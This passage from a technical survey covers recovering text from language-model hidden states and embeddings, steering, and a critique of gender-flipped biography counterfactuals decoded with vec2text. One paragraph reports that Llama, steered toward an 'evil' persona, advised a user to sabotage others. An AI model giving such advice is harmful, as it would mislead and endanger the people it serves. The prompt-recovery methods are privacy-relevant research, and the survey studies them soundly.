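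The proof fixes two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and treats the model's weights $\theta$ as the variable. If $r(s;\theta)$ is the last-token state, the prompts collide exactly where

$$g(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2 = 0.$$

1. With smooth activation functions, every operation in the network is real-analytic, which means that near any point it equals its Taylor series. So $g$ is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a curve on a page has no area.
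2. $g$ is not zero everywhere, because it's possible to write down weights that separate the two prompts. If they end in different tokens, for example, switching off all the layers leaves only the embeddings of those tokens, which can differ.
3. Training starts from random weights with a continuous distribution, and these fall in a set of zero volume with probability zero.
4. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it does not squash a region that has volume into one that has none. The probability therefore stays at zero after any finite number of steps.

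A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has finitely many pairs of prompts, so the result extends from one pair to all of them. Someone could still create a collision by giving two words the same embedding, but random initialisation won't produce one.

The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last, both far above their collision threshold of $10^{-6}$. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. Storing the weights in 4 bits caused no collisions either, but storing the hidden states in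 4 bits can. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found a small number of collisions when he stored the states in 4 bits and none at 8 bits.

### Reading a prompt back from its states

Injectivity guarantees that the answer is unique, and Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SipIt, to find it. SipIt needs the model and the hidden states of all the tokens at one layer. It uses the fact that the state at position $t$ depends only on the first $t$ tokens.

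Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "a b". SipIt runs the model on each of the three tokens, and only "a" produces the first state. It then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" produces the second state. A prompt of $T$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal{V}|$ takes at most $T|\mathcal{V}|$ trials. For a 20-token GPT-2 prompt, that is about a million trials, compared with $10^{94}$ possible prompts.

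SipIt uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, whereas trying tokens in random order took about 65 minutes. One prompt in ten was a random string of tokens, and SipIt did just as well on those because it has no language prior and accepts a token only if running the model with that token reproduces the state. But it needs a state for every token, and Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient algorithm for recovering a prompt from its last state alone.

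Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower method that shows more of what happens during the search. SipIt tests real tokens throughout its search, while this method puts a free vector in place of the next token's embedding and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model's state matches the target. It then tests real tokens near that vector and takes the first one that reproduces the state, or the nearest one if none does.

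In tests on GPT-2 Small with 10-token prompts, the gradient method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with 1,000 steps per token and up to 2,000 candidates, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. The paper attributes the improvement to the wider choice of candidates, but the extra steps evidently helped too, because 2,000 steps with the original 2,000 candidates gave about 84%. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SipIt recovered every prompt and was 27 to 47 times faster than the gradient method. Most of the gradient method's errors were on very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings are close together. It recovered names and numbers more reliably.

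The method also checks its own output. After choosing a token, it runs the model on that token and measures the squared difference between the result and the target state. The running total stayed around $10^{-11}$ for prompts that the method recovered exactly. It jumped when the method chose a wrong token, and by the end of the prompt the totals for exact and failed recoveries were about ten orders of magnitude apart. The total can therefore be used to check whether the search has found the right text, even when that text is unknown. The same check would show whether any token reproduces an altered state.

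### Vectors with no text behind them

GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. Each prompt produces one last-token state, which is a point in a continuous vector space. Finitely many points fill none of that space's volume, so almost every vector in it corresponds to no prompt.

The obstacle is the vocabulary, not the layers. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that GPT-style transformers are almost always surjective if the input can be any sequence of vectors, including vectors that are not the embeddings of words. A transformer layer adds something to its input, so it has the form $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, where LN is a normalisation that keeps its output within a fixed size. To reach a target $y$, we need an $x$ that satisfies

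$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

The right-hand side stays within a fixed distance of $y$, so it maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of this kind has a fixed point, which is the required input. Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors for GPT-2 whose final states decode to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published long after the model was trained. They note that the theorem does not extend to ordinary prompts, because those consist of tokens from a fixed list.

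Counting alone doesn't settle whether an intervention's altered state matches any text, because that state isn't a random point. The mean shift is the difference between two groups' average states, and the same weights produced all the states being averaged, so the altered state could match a text's state by construction. For example, if one group contained only prompt $a$ and the other only prompt $b$, the shift would be $r(a) - r(b)$, and adding it to $r(b)$ would give exactly $r(a)$.

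Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that this doesn't happen with realistic groups. They studied *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden states at every token position while the model runs. With the usual choice of vector, this is the mean shift applied to hidden states. Write $\tilde{r}(s;\theta)$ for a state of prompt $s$ after steering and $r(s';\theta)$ for an ordinary state of a candidate prompt $s'$. A match requires

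$$\lVert r(s';\theta) - \tilde{r}(s;\theta) \rVert^2 = 0.$$

The steering vector is an average of states, so it is also a real-analytic function of the weights, and the earlier argument applies. The expression comparing the steered state with a prompt's state is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which it is positive, provided each group has at least two prompts and the prompts vary in length and wording. This rules out the first case, so the steered state almost surely matches no prompt. Someone could design a vector to force a match at one position, but the states would almost surely differ at the next.

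They also ran SipIt on steered states from the chat versions of three small models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B), using two steering vectors and 10 prompts for each. SipIt recovered the prompts without steering, but with steering it failed at the first token every time, because no token in the vocabulary produced a state close to the steered one. The first state depends only on the first token, so this also rules out every longer prompt that would have to match from its first token on.

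Mishra and colleagues then chose the nearest token at each position anyway. This usually returned the original prompt word for word, and otherwise came close, even when they steered more strongly. One prompt asked how to get ahead in a career quickly. Without steering, Llama gave advice about setting goals and building skills. Steered towards an "evil" persona, it advised the user not to hesitate to sabotage others. The nearest tokens to the steered states still spelled out the original question, so the decoded text did not reflect the change in behaviour.

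A little geometry shows how this can happen. Let $h$ be the original token's state, $\delta$ the shift, and $h_v$ the state that a rival token would have produced. The shifted state $h + \delta$ is closer to the rival only if

$$\delta \cdot \frac{h_v - h}{\lVert h_v - h \rVert} > \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h_v - h \rVert .$$

For the nearest token to change to a rival, such as from "she" to "he" in a gender flip, the shift has to carry the state more than halfway towards the rival's state, measured along the line that joins them. A shift in some other direction may leave the nearest token unchanged, however long it is. Nikolaou and colleagues prove the special case that SipIt still returns the original text if the shift is shorter than half the smallest gap between any two tokens' states.

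### How much the theorem rules out

An altered state with no exact match might still be close to the state of a real text. Similarly, almost no real number is a fraction, but every real number has fractions arbitrarily close to it. The set of possible prompts is finite, so there must be some gaps between their states, but the theorem doesn't establish how wide they are. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate closeness for future work. In their tests, the steered states were well away from the state of any token, but the steering vectors were strong enough to change a model's behaviour visibly, and a weaker shift might land closer to a real text. Slightly different states can also lead to nearly the same predictions, and then the lack of an exact match would matter little in practice.

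The theorem also covers only states at individual token positions in left-to-right models. The vector in the biography experiments is an average over all tokens from GTR, a bidirectional encoder, so neither this proof nor the proof of injectivity applies to it. The counting argument does apply, because finitely many texts have finitely many embeddings. For a flipped biography, the embedding of one real text, the reference counterfactual $s^*$, should also be close to the altered vector, but how close has to be measured.

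### Choosing a nearby text

If no text matches the altered vector, decoding it means choosing a plausible text whose vector is close, and the result depends on the rule used to choose. Suppose only four texts exist and their embeddings lie on a line, at the positions in the table. The texts about women have a mean position of 6.5, and those about men have a mean of 1, so a mean shift from women to men subtracts 5.5. This shift moves "She is a midwife" from 8 to 2.5, where there is no text.

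One rule picks the nearest text. Another, Bayes' rule, multiplies the inverter's language prior by a factor that shrinks as the distance $d$ grows, here $e^{-d^2/2}$.

| Text | Position | Distance from 2.5 | Prior | Prior × $e^{-d^2/2}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He is a surgeon | 0 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.0220 |
| He is a midwife | 2 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0177 |
| She is a surgeon | 5 | 2.5 | 0.18 | 0.0079 |
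| She is a midwife | 8 | 5.5 | 0.30 | below 0.0001 |

The nearest text is "He is a midwife", the correct counterfactual. Bayes' rule returns "He is a surgeon", because male midwives were rare in this inverter's training data. A reader of that output might attribute the change of job to the intervention, when it came from the decoder. If the factor fell off faster, as $e^{-2d^2}$, both rules would choose the midwife, so the result also depends on how heavily the decoder weights the vector relative to its prior.

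On a line there is only one natural way to measure distance. In hundreds of dimensions there are many, and the choice can matter enormously. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, added noise to hidden states from Mistral-7B, concentrating it in 128 directions, and tried to identify the original prompt among a set of candidates. Ordinary Euclidean distance picked the right prompt 7% of the time. The Mahalanobis distance,

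$$d^2 = (\tilde{h} - h_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (\tilde{h} - h_c),$$

picked it 100% of the time. Here $\tilde{h}$ is the noisy state, $h_c$ a candidate's state and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the noise, so differences in the noisy directions count for little. Bell wanted to undo the change to the vector. Someone decoding a gender flip wants to keep it, and a distance that discounted the gender direction in the same way would tend to bring back the original "she".

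The prior is a source of error, but it is also useful, because fitting the target closely does not by itself produce readable text. An experiment on a related problem illustrates this. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) had a model write number sequences under an instruction to love a certain animal, then searched for the instruction that made those sequences most probable. The table gives the average loss (lower means the instruction fits the sequences better) and the number of searches whose result named the animal.

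| Prompt | Loss | Named the animal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The true instruction | 0.410 | |
| No prompt | 0.523 | |
| Best of the gradient-based token searches | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| SALVE, the method of Hu and colleagues | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |

The token searches found prompts that fitted the data much better than no prompt, but the prompts were gibberish. SALVE first fits free vectors to the data, then uses the same model to put them into words and keeps the sentences that fit best. The model's tendency to produce plausible instructions led the search to a better answer. This helped because the true answer was an ordinary instruction, but an altered vector may not correspond to one.

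### A whole dialogue as one short query

Conversational search provides a practical case of decoding a vector that has no obvious text. A *session encoder* turns the whole dialogue so far into one vector, which the search engine uses to find passages with similar vectors. To learn what such a vector represents, Cheng, Mao and Dou (2024), in *Interpreting Conversational Dense Retrieval by Rewriting-Enhanced Inversion of Session Embedding*, trained vec2text on an encoder for single queries and applied it to session vectors. They could do this because a session encoder usually starts as a single-query encoder and continues to share its vector space. The output is one short query that should find roughly the same passages as the dialogue, which is more informative than recovering the dialogue they already had.

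The experiments used two kinds of session encoder. The imitation type learns to reproduce the query encoder's embedding of a human-written query that sums up the user's request. The contrastive type learns only to rank relevant passages above irrelevant ones. The table shows results for three underlying query encoders on one set of test dialogues. MRR ranges from 0 to 100 and is higher when the first relevant passage is nearer the top of the results.

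| Session encoder | Cosine similarity of decoded query to session vector | MRR with session vector | MRR with decoded query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation, ANCE | 0.999 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| Imitation, BGE | 0.972 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| Imitation, GTR | 0.958 | 74.9 | 74.2 |
| Contrastive, ANCE | 0.974 | 62.8 | 47.6 |
| Contrastive, GTR | 0.778 | 53.8 | 56.4 |
| Contrastive, BGE | 0.736 | 59.6 | 55.2 |

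Imitation keeps session vectors close to the embeddings of real queries, so vec2text can find a text whose embedding nearly matches. Contrastive training has no such constraint, and with GTR and BGE the embedding of the best text found was far from the session vector. But cosine similarity was a poor predictor of how well the text could replace the vector in search. The decoded query for contrastive GTR worked slightly better than the vector itself. With contrastive ANCE the similarity was 0.974, yet using the decoded query lowered MRR by 15 points, and by about 11 on each of two other sets of dialogues. One possible explanation is that ANCE gives even unrelated texts very similar vectors.

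The starting guess hardly matters for embeddings of real texts, but it could change the wording here. In one dialogue about sociology, the user asked what the functionalist theory was. Starting from its own first guess, vec2text returned that question. Starting from a rewritten version of the question, it returned one about "comte's functionalist theory in philosophy", which includes Auguste Comte's name from earlier in the dialogue and scored more than twice as high in search. Cheng and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the difference, but across their three test sets, the choice of starting text changed the average MRR for the GTR encoders by less than three points.

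## What text comes out when gender is flipped in biographies?

Avitan and colleagues posted the first version of their study in February 2024 and published the final one in April 2025. They appear to have been the first to decode altered representations with vec2text, and they had people read the results. The flipped biographies usually read as being about someone of the intended gender. Many also change the person's school, specialty or job, but the published measurements don't show how often that happens.

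### The set-up

The original GTR inverter was trained on 32-token passages, which are too short for most of *Bias in Bios*. Avitan and colleagues therefore trained their own inverter for 30 epochs on 64-token Wikipedia passages from the Natural Questions dataset, then for 20 more on biographies. In their appendix, they report also training a corrector on biographies for 10 epochs. But in the main text, they report using a ready-made Natural Questions corrector from Morris and colleagues, at least for the classifier experiment, so it's unclear which corrector produced which texts. For that experiment, they decoded with 20 rounds of correction and a beam width of four.

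They applied three interventions to the averaged GTR vectors: LEACE, which erases gender, MiMiC, which flips it, and MiMiC+, which flips it and overshoots. The word analysis used 7,578 biographies of men and 6,982 of women, all of 64 tokens or fewer, from the dataset's development set, the part held back for tuning. These conditions make decoding easier, because the decoder was trained on texts of matching length and subject matter.

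The study has no BLEU score or exact-match rate for the plain reconstructions, so readers can judge how faithful the decoder was before any intervention only from printed examples and some indirect evidence from classifiers.

### Before and after

In the examples below, bold marks an intended change and italics mark off-target ones. The middle column contains the plain reconstruction, not the original.

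| Intervention | Plain reconstruction | Decoded counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiMiC, man to woman | "He is board certified by the American Board of Pediatrics" | "**She** is board-certified by the *American Academy of Nurse Practitioners* in Pediatrics" |
| MiMiC+, man to woman | "He practices in Fayetteville, Arkansas and has the professional credentials of MD" | "**She** practices in Fayetteville, Arkansas and has the professional credentials of *RN*" |
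| MiMiC, woman to man | "Prior to moving to New York, Naomi worked as a registered nurse" | "Prior to *joining Manhattan*, she worked as an RN *in the Emergency Department*" |

The gender in Naomi's biography did not flip from "she", although the decoder rewrote the sentence around her. The pediatrician keeps the title "Dr." and the same medical school but gains a nursing credential. The Arkansas doctor becomes a registered nurse, and in the same text the license number changes from 67 to 325 and the surname from Firstseine to Roberts.

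The license number is probably inversion error, since its digits have nothing to do with gender. The change from MD to RN is harder to attribute. The average difference between men's and women's vectors may partly encode nursing, or the decoder's language prior may favor female nurses.

The same problem affects the example that Avitan and colleagues use to introduce their method. The biography of Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer, mentions no field of law. After MiMiC, Ms. Wax practices employment, real estate, bankruptcy and family law. After MiMiC+, she is "Ms. Barry" and works entirely in family law, including child custody. Avitan and colleagues mark such additions as stereotypical or otherwise undesired. They acknowledge that the inverter often changes numbers and places or paraphrases the text, and that they could not fully separate those changes from the effects of the intervention.

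### Which gender readers saw

Avitan and colleagues hired five native English speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The annotators saw an original biography and its decoded counterfactual in random order. They judged which text was more readable and which was more grammatical, with "same" as an option, and then labeled the subject of each as male, female or unclear. Each condition received 100 judgments, which would cover only 20 pairs if all five annotators read every pair.

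| Intervention | Originals: male / female / unclear | Decoded texts: male / female / unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiMiC, women to men | 3 / 97 / 0 | 82 / 17 / 1 |
| MiMiC, men to women | 90 / 10 / 0 | 9 / 86 / 5 |
| MiMiC+, women to men | 12 / 87 / 1 | 84 / 16 / 0 |
| MiMiC+, men to women | 91 / 9 / 0 | 9 / 88 / 3 |
| LEACE, women | 11 / 85 / 4 | 66 / 26 / 8 |
| LEACE, men | 92 / 5 / 3 | 64 / 32 / 4 |

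After a flip, 82% to 88% of the annotators' judgments matched the target gender. This is closer to complete success than it looks, because their judgments matched the dataset's label for the original biographies only 90% of the time on average, and a flipped biography can hardly indicate gender more clearly than a real one.

An earlier evaluation also suggests that some of the misses were annotator errors rather than failures of the method. For the May 2024 preprint of the study, Avitan and colleagues asked three science students to judge the decoded texts, and 96% read as the target gender after MiMiC in both directions. The students agreed with each other far more than the online annotators did, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92 compared with 0.60, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. However, the preprint used an inverter with different training, so the change of judges may not explain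 the whole difference.

These judgments concern the person as a whole, so an annotator who reads "she" in one sentence and "Mr." in the next still has to pick one answer. The annotators also didn't have to say whether the biography kept its facts. The instructions include an example in which a man who handles estates and trusts becomes a woman who handles "medical matters", including elder care and medical malpractice. They give "same" as the answer on readability, which is reasonable, but no other question covered the change of specialty.

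### Erasure did not make the text neutral

Text decoded after LEACE usually still indicated a gender. Only 8% of judgments on women's biographies and 4% on men's were "unclear", while 66% of the judgments on women's biographies were "male".

After LEACE, however, the annotators read 66% of the women's biographies and 64% of the men's as male (last two rows of the table), a difference that is not significant in a chi-square test (p = 0.37). So for the group as a whole, the gender of the decoded text depended very little on the gender of the original, which is roughly what erasure is defined to achieve. The decoder still had to supply a pronoun for each individual text.

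The inverter produced "he" about twice as often as "she". The mix of biographies doesn't explain this, because only 52% of those in the word analysis are of men. The Wikipedia passages on which the inverter first trained may have contributed, but nobody has tested that. Erasure also doesn't always produce this imbalance. In the preprint by Avitan and colleagues, the students read 40% of the LEACE texts as male, whether the original biography was of a woman or a man. They marked 16% of the texts from women's biographies and 28% of those from men's as unclear.

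Many LEACE texts are inconsistent in gender rather than neutral. One begins "She focuses her practice on partnering with businesses" and then refers to the same person as Mr. Robinson. In another, "He has helped hundreds of people" describes someone named Diana.

### Whether the writing got worse

Avitan and colleagues conclude that the interventions did not degrade the text, except that changing women to men made it less readable. Their counts suggest a wider loss of quality. The p-values in the table come from a different test, explained below, applied to the published counts.

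| Intervention | Readability: prefer original / counterfactual / same | p | Grammar: prefer original / counterfactual / same | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiMiC, women to men | 71 / 21 / 8 | < 0.0001 | 37 / 6 / 57 | < 0.0001 |
| MiMiC, men to women | 41 / 44 / 15 | 0.67 | 30 / 18 / 52 | 0.056 |
| MiMiC+, women to men | 76 / 14 / 10 | < 0.0001 | 38 / 13 / 49 | 0.0003 |
| MiMiC+, men to women | 41 / 46 / 13 | 0.74 | 34 / 21 / 45 | 0.052 |
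| LEACE, women | 55 / 16 / 29 | < 0.0001 | 36 / 16 / 48 | 0.004 |
| LEACE, men | 52 / 28 / 20 | 0.005 | 29 / 13 / 58 | 0.010 |

The published test checks whether annotators preferred the original in significantly more than half of all 100 judgments. Every "same" answer therefore counts against the original, which needs at least 59 votes to reach significance. When annotators judged grammar after MiMiC changed the gender from female to male, they preferred the original 37 times and the counterfactual 6 times, and saw no difference 57 times. With 57 ties, the original could have received at most 43 votes, so the test could not have found a significant preference for it. The published p-value is 1.00.

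The sign test is the usual choice for paired preferences, as *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) notes. It leaves out ties and checks whether the remaining votes could plausibly have come from an even split. A split of 37 to 6 could not, because the chance of one at least that lopsided is less than one in a million. On this test, annotators significantly preferred the original in eight of the twelve comparisons, whereas the published test found a preference in two. The four comparisons without a significant preference on the sign test are all flips from men to women. In those, annotators had no preference on readability, and their preference for the original's grammar was just short of significance. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* used a trinomial test, which includes ties, because its data had many of them. That test gives p-values just below 0.05 for the two grammar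 comparisons.

Dropping ties makes a preference look stronger than it is. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) calls it a best case for detecting a difference and considers giving each side half a vote for every tie instead. With ties split this way, the original still wins the 37-to-6 comparison, by 65.5 to 34.5. About half the grammar judgments were ties, so a typical counterfactual was no less grammatical than its original, but when annotators did see a difference, they mostly favored the original. All of these tests also treat the 100 judgments as independent, although they came from five people who probably read the same texts. This makes the weaker results less certain, but it can't account for a result as lopsided as 37 to 6.

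The reasoning from the p-values is also a problem. A p-value above 0.05 means that a test did not find a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. At one point in the main text, Avitan and colleagues describe such values as "evidence for a preference" for the original, which contradicts the caption of their results table.

The annotators compared the counterfactuals with the original biographies, so the loss of quality could come from the decoder, the intervention or both. The decoder's ordinary errors are probably not the whole cause, because readability fell sharply only when women became men, even though the same decoder produced the text in both directions. But with perhaps 20 biographies in each condition, an unlucky sample could also produce such a gap.

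The students in the preprint compared decoded texts with and without an intervention, which is the more informative comparison. They saw no difference in 62% to 77% of cases. Otherwise they tended to prefer the text without an intervention, by 18% to 9% over MiMiC, 15% to 7% over LEACE, and 30% to 8% over MiMiC+. The intervention evidently damages the text somewhat, and overshooting damages it more.

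### Why the decoded texts score well on perplexity

Avitan and colleagues also measured perplexity, where lower is better. The table compares the averages in their published paper with those in their preprint. The scores come from the language models Mistral 7B and GPT-2.

| Texts | Mistral 7B, published | GPT-2, published | Mistral 7B, preprint | GPT-2, preprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
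| Original biographies | 22.62 | 104.67 | 20.64 | 82.61 |
| Plain reconstructions | 18.17 | 52.58 | 46.71 | 102.07 |
| LEACE | 18.82 | 53.42 | 48.49 | 104.38 |
| MiMiC | 18.29 | 51.55 | 52.22 | 100.61 |
| MiMiC+ | 19.14 | 48.84 | 62.91 | 104.57 |

In the published version, decoding makes the text more predictable (lower in perplexity) than the original, and the interventions have little further effect on predictability. In the preprint, decoding made the text much less predictable. The inverter's training and the sample of biographies both changed between the two versions. Decoding therefore does not always lower perplexity, and the published result applies to one particular decoder.

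A decoder can also lower perplexity by replacing a rare surname or an obscure college with a common one, which makes the text easier for a language model to predict but less faithful to the original. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) showed in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* that repeated passages also reduce perplexity without improving the text, and that length and punctuation affect it too. The printed reconstructions contain repetition of this kind, such as an architect's degree from a "School of Design and Design" and a film scholar's publications in "Latin American Studies, Latin American Studies".

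*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports a similar problem with text that language models generated after researchers altered their internal states. Perplexity scores did not agree with coherence scores, and the paper suggests this is because highly repetitive text is easy to predict. One remedy is to combine perplexity with a count of distinct word pairs, as *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) does when scoring written explanations.

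Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity can miss changes in meaning, so they added the human judgments. In their results, GPT-2 assigns the lowest perplexity to the MiMiC+ texts, which they criticize for stereotyped additions and heavily rewritten sentences. Changing "MD" to "RN", for example, need not raise perplexity, because "RN" is as easy to predict, and often easier after "she".

### Which words changed

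To find changes across thousands of texts, Avitan and colleagues compared how often each word appears in the decoded counterfactuals and in the plain reconstructions. For a word $w$, the score is

$$\log \frac{p(w \mid \text{decoded after the intervention})}{p(w \mid \text{decoded without it})}.$$

They derive it as a difference between two values of pointwise mutual information, which measures how strongly a word is associated with one set of texts, but it reduces to the logarithm of this frequency ratio. A word that becomes four times as common scores $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, and one whose frequency stays the same scores 0.

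Plain reconstructions are a sensible baseline. If the decoder habitually drops middle names or overuses "University", it does so in both sets of texts, so these errors cancel out in the comparison. They cancel only partly if the decoder makes more errors on altered vectors.

These are some of the words with the largest shifts.

| Intervention | More frequent | Less frequent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiMiC, men to women | ms, she's, marie, newborn, maternal, domestic | himself, enterprise, prof, hardware, acoustic |
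| MiMiC, women to men | mr, him, robert, developer, managers | she's, mrs, caring, classrooms, lingerie |
| LEACE, women | him, he's, mr, authority, adventure | compassion, babies, classrooms, volunteering |
| LEACE, men | ms, colleagues, leaders, teach | elite, theater, mentor, hollywood |

Avitan and colleagues also noticed that when male doctors were changed to women, the decoded text often replaced "Dr." with "Ms." They interpret the pattern as evidence that language models encode gender through subtle cues as well as pronouns. The encoder probably does link gender to such cues, but the word scores can't show how strongly, because the decoder's prior could also add a word such as "newborn" to a woman's biography. The baseline doesn't remove that effect, since reconstructing a man's biography without the intervention never triggers it. Saillenfest later included a control that can check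 for the effect by swapping the pronouns in the original text by rule, then encoding and decoding the result without any intervention.

The themes are also less clear than a selection of words suggests. The full lists have 30 words each and contain a lot of junk, such as "kau", "0560" and "1215242727". A ratio favors rare words, because a few extra occurrences can multiply their frequency, and the published analysis kept every word that occurred at least five times, while the preprint required 20. The lower threshold may be why neither "she" nor "her" is among the 30 words that rose most when MiMiC turned men into women, although both were at the top of the preprint's list. The words were also grouped into themes by judgment. For example, "authority" counts as a masculine word and "leaders" as a feminine one.

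"He" and "his" are the two words whose use fell most when MiMiC+ changed biographies from male to female, but they are missing from MiMiC's list for the same direction. The overshoot in MiMiC+ apparently removed masculine pronouns more thoroughly, but annotators read similar shares of the texts as female, 88% for MiMiC+ and 86% for MiMiC.

### Using the texts to train a fairer classifier

Avitan and colleagues then put the decoded biographies to practical use. A classifier that predicts occupations may do better on female nurses than on male ones, and adding a flipped copy of every training biography should weaken the link between gender and job. They trained classifiers built on RoBERTa and measured the gap as

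$$\mathrm{Gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{y=1}^{28}\left(\mathrm{TPR}_{F,y} - \mathrm{TPR}_{M,y}\right)^2},$$

where $\mathrm{TPR}_{F,y}$ is the percentage of women in occupation $y$ whom the classifier correctly places there, and $\mathrm{TPR}_{M,y}$ is the same for men. With just three occupations and differences of 20, 10 and 0 points, the gap would be 12.9. Squaring gives large differences extra weight and stops a gap that favors men from canceling one that favors women.

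| Training texts | Accuracy (%) | F1 | Gender gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originals | 86.42 | 79.63 | 14.27 |
| Plain reconstructions only | 81.52 | 72.08 | 13.69 |
| Originals without gender words | 85.33 | 77.75 | 11.22 |
| Originals + LEACE texts | 86.59 | 81.80 | 12.95 |
| Originals + MiMiC texts | 86.12 | 80.92 | 12.13 |
| Originals + MiMiC+ texts | 85.76 | 80.31 | 10.59 |

F1 combines how many members of an occupation the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that occupation. All three kinds of decoded text raised F1 and narrowed the gap, with little or no loss of accuracy. Avitan and colleagues also say that the augmented data gave fairer results than removing gender words, but in their table this is true only for MiMiC+, where the gap was 0.63 points smaller. Deleting the words narrowed the gap more than adding LEACE or MiMiC texts did, although it lowered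 accuracy by about a point.

The reliability of the 0.63-point difference is doubtful. Each figure averages three training runs, and the table lists spreads of 0.00 to 0.02 without units. If these are fractions, a spread of 0.01 is a full percentage point. In the preprint, the spreads for the gap ranged from 0.2 to 1.1 points.

Accuracy was 4.9 points lower when the classifier was trained on plain reconstructions alone. This is the closest the study comes to measuring how much occupational information the decoder loses, but the training and scoring data may overlap. According to the appendix, the classifiers were trained on 7,578 biographies of men and 6,982 of women, the same counts given elsewhere for the short texts in the development set. They were scored on the whole development set of 39,369 biographies. If both descriptions are right, 37% of the texts used for scoring were also used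 for training, which would give a classifier trained on the originals an unfair advantage over one trained only on reconstructions.

The preprint gives some support to this suspicion. Avitan and colleagues trained classifiers there on 77,711 biographies and scored them on the dataset's test set. Training on originals gave 82.50% accuracy and training on reconstructions gave 81.42%, a loss of 1.1 points. It would be odd for accuracy on originals to rise to 86.42% with less than a fifth of the training data, unless the classifier was tested on some of the biographies it was trained on. The appendix may contain the wrong counts, but until someone clears that up, the 1.1-point loss seems the better estimate.

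Some of the gain from augmentation may come from paraphrasing rather than from changing gender. Adding the decoded texts doubles the training set with loose paraphrases of the originals. Paraphrases can help a classifier whatever gender they mention, by making it less dependent on exact wording. The F1 scores are compatible with this explanation, since the largest gain came from LEACE, which doesn't aim for the opposite gender. Neither version of the study includes a classifier trained on the originals plus plain reconstructions, which would show how much of the gain comes from paraphrasing alone.

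The gap is more likely to reflect gender itself, because it shrinks as the intervention gets stronger, from 12.95 with LEACE to 12.13 with MiMiC and 10.59 with MiMiC+. It is unknown how much of the first drop, from 14.27 to 12.95, is due to paraphrasing. The comparison also lacks a classifier trained on the originals plus copies with the gender words swapped by rule. Such copies are easy to make, and training on them would show whether decoding an altered vector works better than replacing "she" with "he".

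## Does the decoded text change the concept and nothing else?

A decoded counterfactual has to change the concept and leave everything else the same, which is much harder than doing just one of these. A decoder could preserve every fact by returning each biography unchanged, or flip the gender in every man's biography by always writing "She is a nurse." In the most direct test so far, the methods that flipped gender most often also changed the most other words.

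### Why the demands conflict

Canby and colleagues measured the conflict with their scores for completeness (how fully a subject's grammatical number flips) and selectivity (here, how well the number of a nearby noun survives). An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective. As they strengthened each intervention, selectivity eventually dropped, and the combined reliability score leveled off or fell. At its best setting in the last layer, AlterRep scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. FGSM, a nonlinear method, scored 0.89 and 0.40.

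The same tension appears when language models write counterfactuals themselves. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models had to edit inputs to change their own predictions. On income data, 97% of the edited inputs changed the prediction when the models could edit freely, but only 36% did when the models were asked for a minimal edit.

With gender, part of the conflict comes from the goal of making one group look like the other. Suppose eight of ten women in a dataset are nurses and two are surgeons, while three of ten men are nurses and seven are surgeons. A map that makes the women's vectors indistinguishable from the men's has to turn at least five nurses into surgeons. A better decoder can't prevent this, because the altered vectors encode the new jobs. The mean shift has a milder version of this problem, since it also carries some occupation information along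 with gender.

### How MUtE maps one group onto the other

Saillenfest designed MUtE (Maximum Utility-preserving Erasure) to match the groups more closely than MiMiC does. It maps each group's representations to a shared bell-shaped distribution, then maps them back using the reverse of the other group's transformation. The first mapping takes several rounds of two steps each.

1. Rotate all the vectors together, so that the axes line up with the directions in which one group varies most. The two groups take turns setting the rotation.
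2. In each coordinate, replace a vector's value with the standard normal value at the same percentile of its own group:

$$\psi_{c,d}(u) = \Phi^{-1}\big(F_{c,d}(u)\big).$$

Here $F_{c,d}(u)$ is the share of group $c$ whose value in coordinate $d$ is at most $u$, and $\Phi$ is the same function for the standard normal distribution. The second step treats each coordinate separately and ignores how coordinates vary together. The next rotation mixes them, so that a later round can correct what an earlier one missed. Both steps are reversible. If $f_c$ stands for all the rounds applied to group $c$, the counterfactual representation is

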